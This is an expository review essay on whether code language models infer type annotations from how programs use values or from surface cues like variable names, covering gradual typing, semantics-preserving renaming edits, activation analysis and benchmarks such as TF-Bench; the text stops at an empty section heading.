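# Do code language models predict types by analysing programs or by reading surface cues?

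## What predicting a type requires, and two ways a model could do it

Code language models are large language models trained wholly or partly on source code. Programmers use them to complete, edit and explain programs. They also do well at a smaller job, filling in missing types. A type is a kind of value. In Python, `str` is the type of text, `int` of whole numbers and `float` of numbers with a fractional part. A type annotation is a label in source code that gives the type of a variable, argument or result, as in `x: float`. A type checker is a program that reads code without running it and reports where the types do not fit together, such as a call that passes text to a function that does arithmetic on it.

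Code language models are good at predicting type annotations, but they are surprisingly easy to mislead. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, took programs for which a model predicted the right type, changed details that don't affect what the program does, such as a variable's name, and got wrong predictions from the same model. When the model was right, it may have worked out the type from what the program does with the value, or it may only have learned that arguments called `n` are usually integers. Telling these apart takes some care because both methods often give the right type.

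### Gradual typing and the missing annotation

Languages such as C++ and Java require every variable to have a type before the program runs. Python and JavaScript, in their original form, require no type annotations, and a mismatch shows up only when the running program reaches it. Gradual typing lets annotated and unannotated code mix in one program. *Gradual Typing* (2019) credits the approach to Siek and Taha's 2006 work and identifies its central device as an unknown type, used wherever the programmer has not specified one. The type checker treats this unknown type as compatible with every other type. It is written `Any` in Python, `any` in TypeScript (a gradually typed version of JavaScript) and `Dyn`, for dynamic, in theoretical work.

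Most Python code has few type annotations. Even in projects that use them, programmers have annotated fewer than 10% of the places that could take one, according to studies cited in *Typify* (Aman, Asaduzzaman and Wang, 2026). Adding the rest by hand is slow. Lucchetti and Guha list Airbnb, Dropbox, Slack and Netflix among the companies that spent several years on it. Researchers are therefore interested in type prediction, which means supplying a missing annotation in a partly annotated program so that the program still passes the type checker.

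Read literally, that definition is too easy to satisfy, because a model could answer `any` every time. *Theory and Applications for Gradual Type Migration* (Mahmoud, 2023), a dissertation on automatic annotation, relies on a theorem called the static gradual guarantee. Under this theorem, a program that passes the checker still passes if someone makes one of its annotations less precise. The theorem concerns a small formal language, but `any` works much the same way in Python and TypeScript. It is nearly always acceptable but gives the reader no information. In very dynamic code, it is sometimes also the only right answer.

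Type precision is how specific a correct type is. Formally, one type is less precise than another if you can get it by replacing parts of the other with `Dyn`, the unknown type. So `Dyn` is less precise than `int`, and a list of unknown things is less precise than a list of strings. Lucchetti and Guha use the word a little more loosely and also count `dict`, Python's general-purpose lookup table, as less precise than `Config`, a type that a program might define for its settings.

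An annotation can also be too precise. Mahmoud's tool searches for annotations that cannot be made more precise, and when she gave it the function that returns its argument unchanged, it annotated the argument as an integer. The checker accepts this, but the function works on any value, and a later caller who passed it a string would get a type error. Passing the checker is therefore a weak standard, since it allows annotations that are too precise as well as ones that are too vague. Lucchetti and Guha instead score a model's answer against the programmer's original annotation, which is stricter and easier to automate but counts some defensible answers as wrong.

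### Why fixed rules work for OCaml and struggle with Python

Compilers for Haskell and OCaml can derive types that the programmer didn't write by applying fixed rules, a process called type inference. The classic method, named after Hindley and Milner, gives every expression an unknown type, collects equations between the unknowns and solves them. For example, in the OCaml function `let inc x = x + 1`, let $a$ be the type of `x` and $b$ the type of the result. In OCaml the plus sign takes two integers and returns an integer, so $a = \text{int}$ and $b = \text{int}$. If the equations have no solution, the compiler rejects the program. This happens with a function that applies its argument to itself, which gives $a = a \to b$, where $a \to b$ is the type of functions from $a$ to $b$, because no finite type satisfies that equation.

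The method works because every variable in these languages has a type, written or not, and a single plus sign can determine it. Python's plus sign adds numbers, joins strings and joins lists, so it narrows down the type much less. Python also runs many programs that OCaml would reject. One of Mahmoud's examples is a function that uses its argument both as a function and as an integer, so the only type that fits the argument is `Dyn`.

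`Dyn` also makes the equations less informative. A gradual type checker requires types only to be consistent, not equal, and every type is consistent with `Dyn`. If $a = b$ and $b = \text{int}$, then $a = \text{int}$, but consistency doesn't carry over in this way. An integer is consistent with `Dyn`, and `Dyn` with a Boolean (a true-or-false value), yet an integer is not consistent with a Boolean. Any unannotated variable may therefore block this kind of inference.

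The result is often several acceptable annotations, none of which is best. Mahmoud describes a program that passes the value true through two functions that return their arguments unchanged, then uses the result as an integer. One can annotate the first function's argument as a Boolean and leave the second's dynamic, or annotate the second's as an integer and leave the first's dynamic. Adding both annotations produces a type error. Neither option is more precise than the other, so one can't choose between them by precision.

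In *What is Decidable about Gradual Types* (2020), Migeed and Palsberg studied how hard the general problem is for the gradually typed lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, integers, Booleans and `Dyn`. (Migeed is the Mahmoud of the dissertation, which includes the same results in fuller form.) They asked four questions about a partly annotated program. A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops and answers it correctly.

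| Question about the program | What is known |
|---|---|
| Can any annotation become more precise? | Decidable, in time proportional to the square of the program's length |
| Is one acceptable version more precise than all the others? | Decidable, in at most exponential time |
| Are there finitely many acceptable versions? | Decidable, in at most exponential time |
| Is there a version that nobody can make more precise? | NP-hard; whether it is decidable is an open problem |

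NP-hard means, roughly, at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody has a fast general method. The difficulty arises in the self-applying function because its argument can have the type "function from anything to integers", the more precise type "function from functions to integers", and so on without end. A search for the most precise type may therefore never finish.

Lucchetti and Guha cite this paper for the claim that gradual type prediction is undecidable, but the paper does not show that. Three of its four questions are decidable and the fourth is open. Undecidability would also hardly block type prediction as Lucchetti and Guha define it, with one annotation predicted at a time and `any` allowed. The hard part is finding an annotation that is both precise and correct.

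A problem that is hard in theory can still be manageable in practice. With $n$ unannotated parameters, each of which could stay dynamic or take a static type, there are $2^n$ combinations to compare. In *Migrating Gradual Types*, Campora, Chen and colleagues (2018) share work between combinations and report that the running time grows only linearly with program size. Mahmoud's comparison shows that this approach can lose precision, as their tool chose less precise types than hers on several small test programs.

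Rule-based type inference is usually criticised for covering too little of real Python. *Generative Type Inference for Python* (2023) attributes this to dynamic features and calls to outside code. Aman and colleagues show that Google's checker Pytype can miss the types of function arguments, although Google advertises it as inferring types even in code without annotations. In their example, the function `get_trigger_dict(seqs, maps)` from the language-processing library AllenNLP loops over `seqs`, loops again over each item, and calls `.lower()` on the inner elements. This gives the rough shape of `seqs` but not its exact type. A call elsewhere in the project shows the exact type by passing in a list of lists of strings. Pytype does not carry this information back from the call to the function, and leaves both arguments as `Any`. Typify, the rule-based tool that Aman and colleagues built,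 follows calls across the whole project and recovers the full types.

So rules can recover types from use in ordinary Python, if they see enough of the program. *QuAC*, another tool built on a similar idea, infers a value's type from the attributes and methods that code accesses on it. Wu and Lemieux (2024) report that it runs nearly a hundred times faster than a method based on a language model and covers nearly half of that method's error-free, non-trivial predictions. The rest are a fair part of the reason to use a language model at all. They are also the predictions for which it would be most useful to know how the model gets its answers, since in at least some of these cases the code may not determine the type and the model may be making a good guess.

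### Two functions worked by hand

Lucchetti and Guha illustrate the task with this function, where the blank marks the missing annotation:

```
def is_palindrome(s: ____):
    s = s.lower()
    return s[::-1] == s
```

The second line calls `.lower()` on `s`. Integers, floats, lists and dictionaries have no such method, so `s` is none of these. The expression `s[::-1]` reverses `s`, so `s` must be a sequence. The comparison `==` works on any two values, so it doesn't narrow the type. Together, these operations narrow the type almost to `str`, the intended answer.

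These operations don't prove that `s` is a `str`. Python's `bytes` type, for raw binary data, also has a `.lower()` method and can be reversed with `[::-1]`, so a checker would accept `s: bytes` in this function. A human reader picks `str` without hesitating, because palindromes involve text and `str` is far more common. Even in this textbook example, choosing `str` depends partly on names and habit, so it is reasonable for a model to pay some attention to names.

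Now take a function where the name is bad evidence:

```
def label(n: ____):
    return n.upper() + ":"
```

By convention `n` is a count, and Lucchetti and Guha use the association of `n` with `int` as their example of a textual shortcut. But integers have no `.upper()` method. Strings and `bytes` do, but Python can't join `bytes` to the text `":"`, so `str` is the only built-in type that fits. Here the variable's use determines its type, and its name suggests the wrong one. The name `n` is a surface cue, a textual feature that correlates with a type but does not determine it.

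A model that answers `int` has followed the cue, but a single correct answer of `str` is only weak evidence that a model analysed the program. The word `upper` tends to appear near strings, and a model could have learned that association without tracking which variable the method belongs to.

### Where in the model the answer forms

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces output one token at a time. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and it updates these vectors through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models that matter here. The vector for a token at a given layer is the model's activation there. Each layer adds its output to what is already in place, so the vector for token $i$ develops as

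$$h_i^{\ell+1} = h_i^{\ell} + f_\ell(h_1^{\ell}, \dots, h_i^{\ell}),$$

where $\ell$ numbers the layers and $f_\ell$ is the computation that layer $\ell$ performs. This running vector is the residual stream. The formula has one consequence that matters a good deal for types: the update for token $i$ draws on tokens up to $i$ and on nothing after it. The model reads strictly from left to right.

An argument's type annotation comes before the code that shows how the function uses the argument, so a model that had read only as far as `def label(n:` would have only names to base its prediction on. Fill-in-the-middle prompts avoid this problem. During training, developers cut about half of the items into a beginning, a middle and an end, put a special marker in front of each piece, and move the middle to the back. The model learns to read the beginning and the end and then write the middle. To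 ask for the type of `n`, one gives the model the code before the gap, the code after it, and then the marker for the middle. The model then writes its prediction.

The last token in such a prompt is the marker that introduces the middle, and the model computes its next token from the residual stream at that position. Information about the type can affect the answer only if it reaches that position. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Activation Steering for Robust Type Prediction in CodeLLMs*, an earlier version of the same research, hypothesise that the model builds a representation of the type at this token before it writes anything, so they measure there. For models further trained to follow instructions in a chat, the 2025 paper phrases the task as a request and starts the model's reply with the code up to the gap, so that the last token before the type is again the place to measure.

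The answer has to end up at the last token, but the model could compute it at an earlier one. One layer could connect `n` with `.upper()` at a token in the function body, and a later layer could copy the result to the last token.

### Three hypotheses and four tests

On the surface-cue hypothesis, the model predicts a type from textual features that tend to accompany it, such as the argument's name, the function's name, or nearby words like `upper`. The hypothesis also includes recall of training data. Lucchetti and Guha note that most of the models they test were trained on the files behind their Python and TypeScript tasks, so a correct answer on an unedited file may come partly from memory.

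Under the computation hypothesis, the model derives a variable's type from how it is used and would give the same answer whatever the variable's name. The strict form of this hypothesis is false, since Lucchetti and Guha collected several thousand failures for each model by renaming identifiers and deleting other type annotations. The number of failures doesn't rule out a looser form, in which the model usually computes the type but occasionally gets it wrong. Their procedure keeps editing a program until the model fails, so the count doesn't show how often a model would fail on an ordinary renamed program.

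Lucchetti and Guha defend a third possibility, which is that the model has learned to compute types from how values are used but does not always do so. We can call this the latent-computation hypothesis. Their 2024 paper offers a specific version, in which unusual code keeps the model from treating the task as type prediction. That version seems too strong for some of the failures, because a model that writes `dict` where the programmer wrote `Config` is evidently predicting a type.

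The hypotheses overlap, and a model could well rely on names for some types and on how variables are used for others. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tests only variables whose type the surrounding code determines, and finds that names were not the main evidence the models needed in those cases. This counts against the view that models rely only on surface cues, but it does not show how the models reached their answers. It also does not cover the many variables in real code whose type the nearby lines do not determine.

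The question is difficult because a model that has only surface cues can give exactly the same wrong answer as a model that can analyse the program but did not do so. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart requires examining their activations, either by training a small classifier to read types from the activations (a probe) or by adding a fixed vector to the activations to change the output (steering). Both methods can mislead, so it helps to decide first what a reliable mechanism for predicting types would have to do.

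1. It depends on how the program uses the variable. If the use changes and the name stays, the answer changes to match.
2. It survives renaming. If the name changes and the use stays, so does the answer.
3. It is shared across programs and languages, and is not a separate trick for each file or syntax.
4. It causes the output. Disrupting it should spoil correct answers, and engaging it should produce them.

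Parts of this list are common in the field. *TypeProbe* (2026), a study of what probes can read from code models, also examines whether type information persists when names contradict it and whether it carries over between languages.

None of the four is enough alone. A model that always answered `str` would give the same answer after every renaming, in every program, without any analysis. Requiring the answer to depend on how a variable is used rules this model out, but a good check needs more than the presence of a telltale method. For example, a function `tag(n, k)` that returns `n.upper() * k` contains the same words as one that returns `k.upper() * n`, but `n` is the string and `k` the number of repetitions in the first, and the roles are swapped in the second. A model that merely associates `upper` with strings cannot get both right.

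Causation has to be tested separately because a model can hold information that it does not use. Suppose a probe finds `str` in the activations for `label(n)` under every renaming, in both Python and TypeScript, but the model keeps writing `int`. The model would still be taking its answer from the name, even though its activations contain the type.

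## How edits that keep a program's behaviour are built

A semantics-preserving edit changes a program's text but not what the program does. For example, one can test whether a model needs a variable's name by changing only that name and querying the model again. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines these edits strictly. On every possible input, the edited program must return the same value or raise the same exception as the original, have the same visible effects, and halt if and only if the original does.

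Nobody can run a program on every possible input, so that paper accepts an edit if every test in the project's test suite has the same outcome before and after. Lucchetti and Guha don't rely on tests. They use only edits that can't change behaviour if a tool applies them correctly. Their approach is close to metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether it does. Here the predicted type should stay the same, because renaming a variable, for example, doesn't change its type. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, reports that the vast majority of the studies it covers use edits that preserve behaviour.

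### From type-checked code to a failing prompt

The procedure starts from real code that already has annotations. For TypeScript, Lucchetti and Guha filtered The Stack, a three-terabyte collection of openly licensed source code, and found 1.1 million files that pass the type checker. For Python they used *ManyTypes4Py* (Mir, Latoškinas and Gousios, 2021), a dataset of 5,382 projects from GitHub.

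The code should pass the type checker because the programmer's annotations serve as the right answers, and a wrong annotation would cause a correct prediction to be marked wrong. Lucchetti and Guha say the Python projects pass, but Mir and colleagues chose those projects because they list mypy, the most used Python type checker, as a dependency. A project that lists mypy probably has annotations, but some of its files may still fail the check. A few of the annotations used as right answers for Python may therefore be wrong.

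Types in real code are also very unevenly distributed. Mir and colleagues count 67,060 types among 869,825 annotations, but the ten most common types account for half of the annotations, and `str`, `None`, `int` and `bool` are far more frequent than the rest. A model could score well on a random sample by favouring `str`, so Lucchetti and Guha let no type occur more than four times in a test set of 100 prompts.

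For each annotation in these files, they blank it out and ask the model to fill it in. If the model gets it right, the program becomes an original prompt, and the search for a failing prompt begins:

```
def find_failing_prompt(program, model):
    target = the programmer's annotation at the blank
    if model(program) != target:
        return nothing              # wrong from the start

    while an edit is still possible:
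        edit = random choice among the allowed edits
        program = apply(edit, program)
        if model(program) != target:
            return program          # first wrong type: stop

    return nothing                  # never wrong: discard
```

Here `model(program)` is the model's single most likely answer. The edits accumulate, so the third edit applies to a program that already contains the first two. Since the loop depends on one model's answers, each model gets its own set of failing prompts, and a prompt that one model gets wrong may be easy for another.

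Only the programmer's annotation counts as right, so for some failing prompts the model gave a different but acceptable type. The introduction to the 2024 version of the paper describes the loop as running until the model's output fails type checking, but the method sections of both versions use the simpler rule.

Lucchetti and Guha ran the search with all four edits together and again with smaller selections, such as renaming variables only. Comparing these runs can show which edits make the model fail. In the 2024 version, they report that renaming variables alone produced 2,697 Python pairs of original and failing prompts for StarCoderBase-1B, a code model with a billion parameters.

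The text of the two programs in a pair can differ quite a lot, even though the paper calls the edits minimal. One edit often changes the text in several places, and the search may need several edits. The mean edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, was 74 for Python and 327 for TypeScript.

### The four edits

Lucchetti and Guha illustrate their edits on a small program about points. It defines a class `Point`, whose `__init__` method runs whenever a program creates a point. The method takes two unannotated arguments, `x` and `y`, and stores them as attributes with the same names. A separate function shifts a point sideways, and the programmer's annotation at the blank was `float`:

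```
def delta_x(p: Point, x: ____):
    p.x = p.x + x
```

The first edit renames an argument of a function or method. For example, it might rename the argument `x` of `delta_x` to `tmp`. The program uses the name `x` for three things: the argument of `delta_x`, an argument of `__init__`, and an attribute of every point. The edit must change only the first. Plain search-and-replace inside `delta_x` would produce `p.tmp = p.tmp + tmp`, which crashes because points have no attribute called `tmp`. The correct result is `p.x = p.x + tmp`.

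To keep a program's behaviour unchanged, Lucchetti and Guha edit its syntax tree, a structured version of the text in which a parser has marked each piece as an argument, an attribute, a type and so on. They use parsers built with Tree-sitter, a widely used parsing tool. When they rename a variable, the new name must differ from every other variable's name, or two variables would merge into one.

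The second edit renames a type that the program defines. `Point` becomes `Type0` in the class definition and also in the annotation `p: Point`. Again the tool has to change every reference and avoid names already in use. After both edits, the class is called `Type0` and the function looks like this:

```
def delta_x(p: Type0, tmp: ____):
    p.x = p.x + tmp
```

The third edit gives a built-in type a second name, or alias. Suppose the file also contained a function `scale(p: Point, k: float)`. The tool could add the line `Type1 = float` and change the annotation to `k: Type1`. Both names refer to the same type, so the program behaves as before, but a model now has to connect `Type1` to `float` to use that annotation.

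The fourth edit deletes an annotation other than the target, so `p: Point` becomes `p`. Python doesn't enforce annotations when a program runs, and the TypeScript compiler strips them when it produces JavaScript. The program should still pass the type checker, since deleting an annotation only makes the program's types less precise.

Lucchetti and Guha use a narrow selection of edits. *Auto-SPT* (2025) lists the edits used in eleven earlier studies. Ten of those studies rename variables, but most also change the program's structure, for example by swapping the branches of an `if` statement or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Lucchetti and Guha don't change the structure. They also keep function and attribute names, so `delta_x` still suggests a difference between two numbers after every edit.

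### How safe the edits are

Edits like these are easy to get wrong. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports a manual check of 39 C and C++ edits from the published software of four earlier studies that described them as semantics-preserving. Of these, 23 changed what the code did.

Deleting annotations and renaming are simpler than most edits in the literature, so they should cause fewer errors, but they can still change what a program does. Lucchetti and Guha note that a program can detect any edit if it uses reflection, which lets it inspect its own code as it runs, but that most test suites don't do this.

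Python code fairly often uses reflection to read annotations. For example, the `dataclass` feature, a common shorthand for defining classes, builds a class's constructor from its annotated fields. Changing `x: float = 0.0` to `x = 0.0` in such a class stops the constructor from accepting an `x`. Renaming an argument can also change behaviour. Python callers may pass an argument by name, as in `delta_x(p, x=2.0)`, and renaming the argument breaks any such call in another file.

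Neither exception does much harm here, because the model is given one file and predicts one type, and a broken call in another file doesn't change the correct type. The more serious concern is that an edit can preserve the program's behaviour and still make the type harder to work out.

### A renamed argument and an invented type

A failure from the Python data shows how small a change can make a model fail. The program is 70 lines long and defines a class `KafkaAvroBackend`, a subclass of `RepositoryBackend`. The class's `__init__` method takes an argument `config`, which the programmer annotated as `dict`, and passes it to two functions, `get_producer_config` and `get_loader_config`.

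StarCoderBase-1B correctly predicted `dict`. After the tool renamed `config` to `__tmp0` in the argument list and the method body, the model predicted `Repository`. Lucchetti and Guha call this a hallucination, meaning that the model made up the type. The model presumably took the word from `RepositoryBackend`.

This is clearly a bad answer, and it suggests that the model relied heavily on the name `config`. But the correct answer isn't obvious from the visible use either. The method only passes the value to functions that it also receives as arguments, and their names still contain "config". Someone reading just these lines might guess `dict` or a special `Config` class. So the example shows that the model relied on the name, but it doesn't show that the model failed to use better evidence.

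### The comparison with mutation testing

Lucchetti and Guha took the idea for their procedure from mutation testing, a way of checking whether a program's tests catch bugs. A tool adds small bugs to the program, for example by changing a 0 to a 1 or `x > y` to `x < y`, and the developer sees whether any test fails.

Mutation testing deliberately changes a program's behaviour to check whether its tests fail, as good tests should. Lucchetti and Guha instead make edits that preserve behaviour, which should affect neither the results of ordinary tests nor a good model's type predictions.

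Lucchetti and Guha cite substantial evidence that, in mutation testing, test suites that catch artificial bugs also tend to catch real ones. This doesn't establish that models that fail on artificially renamed code also fail on the strange code people actually write. Bad names in real code tend to be abbreviations, leftovers from an earlier version or words in another language, and are rarely like `__tmp0`. Lucchetti and Guha acknowledge that their automatic edits may not capture all the variety of real code.

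### Behaviour stays the same but evidence can disappear

Deleting type annotations can remove evidence about the type to be predicted. For this edit, it is hard to accept Lucchetti and Guha's claim that all the information necessary for type prediction is still in the program. Suppose the `Point` class had the line `def __init__(self, x: float, y: float)`. A reader could see from it that a point's `x` is a float, and so that the number added to it in `delta_x` is probably a float too. Deleting those two annotations doesn't change how the program runs, but it removes the best evidence for the answer. A model that switches from `float` to `any` after this edit may be responding sensibly to the loss of evidence.

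Even in the original `Point` program, the code doesn't determine the type of `x`. `delta_x` uses `x` only in the sum `p.x + x`, and nothing in the code fixes the type of `p.x`, so a checker would accept `float`, `int` or even `str` in the blank. We choose a number because `Point`, `delta` and `x` are words from geometry. The renamings remove some of those words, so a worse prediction afterwards would be understandable.

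If a variable's use determines its type, renaming the variable removes no information needed to infer that type. In the earlier example, `n.upper() + ":"`, the type is `str` whatever the variable is called. To interpret a failure after renaming, one therefore needs to know whether the original code determined the type. The search loop doesn't record this, because it only compares the model's answer with the programmer's.

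### Names are often good evidence

People choose names to tell other people what a variable holds, so it would be odd for a good type predictor to ignore them. *Probabilistic Type Inference by Optimising Logical and Natural Constraints* (Vlassi Pandi, Barr and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two sources of information about types. Logical constraints follow from the rules of the type system, while natural constraints are statistical patterns that link types to names, comments and nearby words.

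Their example is a function `addNum(start, end)` that adds its two arguments. Their analysis infers from the plus sign that both arguments have the same type. It can't determine whether that type is number or string, since both support addition in TypeScript. The names make number much more likely, and a human reader would also use them to infer the type.

To measure what each source contributes, they built a tool called OptTyper and tested it on about 10,000 places in TypeScript code that could take an annotation. The natural constraints came from a small neural network that saw only the letters of a name. Accuracy was as follows:

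| Information used | Function arguments | Function results | All places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical constraints only | 6% | 69% | 23% |
| Names only | 82% | 42% | 69% |
| Both | 85% | 69% | 76% |

For arguments, which Lucchetti and Guha also rename, the name alone gives the right type about four times out of five. The 6% for logical constraints probably understates how much one can learn from use, because OptTyper takes these constraints from what the TypeScript compiler can already infer, which Vlassi Pandi and colleagues describe as an incomplete stand-in for a full analysis. The test also covers only the 100 most common library types, so it leaves out types that a project defines itself, such as `Config`. Still, a model that ignored names would lose a lot of useful information.

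OptTyper also offers a reasonable standard for how to combine the two. Let $\mu_v$ be the probabilities that the name of variable $v$ suggests for each type, and $p_v$ the final probabilities. In its basic form, the method solves

$$\min_{P} \sum_v \lVert p_v - \mu_v \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad [\![E]\!]_P = 1,$$

where $P$ collects all the $p_v$, $E$ stands for the logical constraints, and $[\![E]\!]_P$ measures how well $P$ satisfies them, with 1 for full satisfaction. In words, the answer should follow the names as closely as the code allows. If the code rules out a type, no name can bring it back.

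OptTyper predicted the wrong type for an argument named `service`, whose actual type was `NotificationService`. The code called `service.create(...)`, but OptTyper had derived no logical constraint for the argument, so it relied on the name and predicted `Object`. The TypeScript compiler rejects this prediction because `Object` has no `create` method.

By this standard, a code model can use names, but it makes an error when it lets a name outweigh how the program uses the variable. A model that answers `int` for the `n` in `n.upper() + ":"` makes this error, but a model that wrongly guesses the type of `tmp` in `p.x + tmp` may not.

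### Neutral names and contradictory names

Replacing a name with one such as `tmp`, `__tmp0` or `Type0`, which give little hint of any type, removes a cue. If the model then fails, this shows that it needed the cue. A new name can also point to the wrong type, as when the `s` in `is_palindrome(s)` is renamed to `count`. If the model then fails where the use of the variable determines its type, this shows that it relies more on the name than on the code, which would be stronger evidence for the surface-cue hypothesis than a failure with a neutral name.

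Lucchetti and Guha replace names with arbitrary ones, and the examples they show are neutral. TF-Bench, a benchmark for type inference, also rewrites names to remove their meaning, while *TypeProbe* includes names that contradict the type.

Neutral names also have the drawback of looking strange. Few programmers would call an argument `__tmp0`, so a model may have seen very little code like it in training. If the model then fails, the cause might be the loss of the cue in the original name or, as Lucchetti and Guha suspect, the unfamiliar code. Renaming `config` to something ordinary but uninformative, such as `value`, could separate these explanations. If the model still fails, the missing cue is probably the cause.

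### Stopping at the first failure selects borderline prompts

The search loop keeps the first program on which the model goes wrong. This tends to select prompts on which the model is only just wrong. To see why, let the model's margin be

$$m = \log P(t) - \log P(t'),$$

where $t$ is the right type and $t'$ is the most likely wrong one. The model answers correctly as long as $m$ is above zero. Suppose a program starts with a margin of 2.0 and successive edits bring it to 1.3, 0.8, 1.0 and then −0.2. The loop stops there and saves the program. More edits might have pushed the margin down to −3, but the loop never gets that far. (These numbers are made up for illustration.)

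On some failing prompts, the model will strongly favour a wrong type, since a single renaming can remove the main cue. On many others, the right type will probably still be a close second. A small intervention may be enough to restore the right answer on these, so a later correction does not always mean that the model has recovered something it had completely lost.

*Auto-SPT* searches for the combination of edits that most reduces the performance of a clone detector, a model that judges whether two pieces of code do the same thing. It tries many combinations and drops any that fail an equivalence check. Applied to type prediction, this search should produce prompts on which the model is more firmly wrong, and correcting those errors would be more impressive.

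Repeated attempts also mean that the number of failing prompts isn't a failure rate. If each edit had an independent 5% chance of causing a wrong answer, about 64% of programs with room for twenty edits would be in the failing set. Estimating how often renaming misleads a model requires choosing the edits in advance, applying them to every program and counting the failures.

The loop also discards the programs on which the model never fails. Lucchetti and Guha say this may happen when the original prompt is particularly simple. That may explain many of these cases, but a model that computes types from use would also answer correctly after every renaming, so the discarded programs may include some of the best behavioural evidence for the computation hypothesis. It would be useful to know how many programs were discarded, and in how many of them the code determines the type.

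## What accuracy shows when the names are taken away

Several studies measure how much renaming lowers a model's accuracy, using only the model's output. The oldest study tested networks much smaller than today's code models and found a similar weakness.

### Small networks in 2020

Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, trained neural networks to predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript code from popular GitHub projects. In one example, a function takes a colour code as text and calls `hex.substring(1)`. After they renamed `hex` to `color`, the network labelled the argument a number with 90% confidence, although JavaScript numbers have no `substring` method.

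They report accuracy on the unedited code and robustness, the share of predictions that no permitted edit turns into a wrong type. To estimate robustness, they ran 1,000 rounds of attack with renamings and similar substitutions and another 300 with structural edits, such as inserting code that has no effect. Their set of edits is wider than the four that Lucchetti and Guha use and includes some that change what the program does but not its types, such as replacing the number 2 with 7.

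With ordinary training, Bielik and Vechev's five networks had accuracies between 82.6% and 89.3% but robustness of only 44.9% to 52.4%. They take this to mean that, for every second prediction, some edit turns a right answer into a wrong one. Their formula doesn't quite support that, because it also counts predictions that were wrong from the start as not robust. The network that ended up with the best robustness on the full dataset began with 86.7% accuracy and 52.1% robustness, so edits could turn about 35% of all its predictions, or 40% of the correct ones, from right to wrong. That is still a large share, though it is a worst case over hundreds of attempts.

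To improve robustness, they started with adversarial training, which trains the network on the most damaging edits it can find. If $x$ is a program with a place to label, $y$ the right type, $\Delta(x)$ the permitted edits and $\ell$ the network's error, the training looks for the network $f$ that solves

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \subseteq \Delta(x)} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

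This raised robustness only from 52.1% to 57.9%. Bielik and Vechev attribute the small gain to such networks reading the whole program, often hundreds of lines, so that a change anywhere can disturb every prediction. To reduce the network's input, they represent the program as a graph, with edges that link, for example, two uses of the same variable, and delete as many edges as they can without making the predictions worse. To predict what `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)` returns, it is enough to know that the code calls `parseInt` with two arguments.

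They also let the network abstain when it is unsure, and they train several networks in sequence, so that each can use the types earlier ones predicted with confidence. Once one network has predicted that `parseInt` returns a number, the next can learn that `v` in `v = parseInt(...)` is a number too. A rule-based tool works through a program in a similar way. With all the techniques combined, and a final network that cannot abstain, robustness reached 67.0% and accuracy 87.7%. Edits could still overturn about 24% of the correct predictions.

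Part of this gain came from hiding irrelevant text from the network, so it is weak evidence that the network learned to analyse how code uses a value. The `parseInt` example also shows that a robust prediction can depend on a name. That's reasonable here, since `parseInt` is a standard function that always returns a number. But it means a model can stay accurate when variables are renamed and still rely on names that nobody changes.

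At about the same time, other groups, including Yefet and colleagues, also attacked code models by changing the names in programs. According to Bielik and Vechev, Yefet and colleagues used gradients to choose their edits, calculating which changes would most increase the model's error.

Hooda and colleagues asked a broader question in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024). They used counterfactual analysis, which compares how a model behaves on a program and on a version changed in some chosen way. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) group this work with other tests in which models generate facts about programs. They object that such tests also depend on how well a model knows particular outside tools, so a model could do badly for reasons that have little to do with understanding code. In their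 own benchmark, TF-Bench, models only have to give types.

### A benchmark in which the code determines the type

TF-Bench has 188 tasks, each built from a function in the Prelude, the standard library that Haskell programs load by default. The model receives the function's code and the types of all the functions it calls, and has to predict the function's own type. The percentages that He and colleagues report work out to 50 functions that work on fixed types such as integers, 61 that work on any type, and 77 that work on any type that meets some condition, such as having values that can be compared for equality.

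Haskell suits this purpose because its type inference yields a single most general type, whereas in Python several annotations can be acceptable and the programmer's own may not be the best. For example, the Haskell function that returns its argument unchanged has the type `a -> a`, where `a` stands for any type. A Haskell compiler would also accept the annotation `Int -> Int`, but TF-Bench counts an answer as wrong if it is narrower than the code requires. The choice of letter doesn't matter, so `b -> b` is also correct. To check an answer, He and colleagues generate a small Haskell program that compiles only if the model's type and the correct type are the same.

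To take the names away, they apply three rewriting operators:

- Names of types and of type classes (the conditions that a type can meet), such as `Int`, `Bool` or `Eq`, become `T1`, `T2` and so on.
- Type variables such as `a` and `b` become `t1`, `t2` and so on.
- Names of functions, variables and operators become `f1`, `f2` and so on.

The rewritten program has to compile. He and colleagues illustrate the result with `break`, a function that splits a list at the first item that passes a test `p`. The task supplies this definition and these types:

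```
break p = span (not . p)

span :: (a -> Bool) -> [a] -> ([a], [a])
(.)  :: (b -> c) -> (a -> b) -> a -> c
not  :: Bool -> Bool
```

Here `[a]` is a list of items of type `a`, and the dot joins two functions into one that applies them in turn. After rewriting, the same task looks like this:

```
f1 p = f2 (f3 `f4` p)

f2 :: (t1 -> T1) -> [t1] -> ([t1], [t1])
f4 :: (t1 -> t2) -> (t3 -> t1) -> t3 -> t2
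f3 :: T1 -> T1
```

One can still work out the type of `f1`. The function `f4` composes `f3` with `p`. Since `f3` takes a `T1` and returns a `T1`, `p` must return a `T1`, and the composed function takes whatever `p` takes and returns a `T1`. `f2` takes a function of this type as its first argument, then turns a list into a pair of lists. So `f1` has the type `(t1 -> T1) -> [t1] -> ([t1], [t1])`.

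This is the same as the type of `f2`, which the task supplies. A model could get this task right just by copying the type of the outermost function. It is unclear how many of the 188 tasks allow such copying, but the example shows that a program without meaningful names can still contain surface cues.

In one respect, TF-Bench (He et al.) is a cleaner test than Lucchetti and Guha's edits, which can remove evidence along with an annotation. TF-Bench prompts include the type of every function the code calls, so they still contain everything needed to derive the type.

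### Scores with and without names

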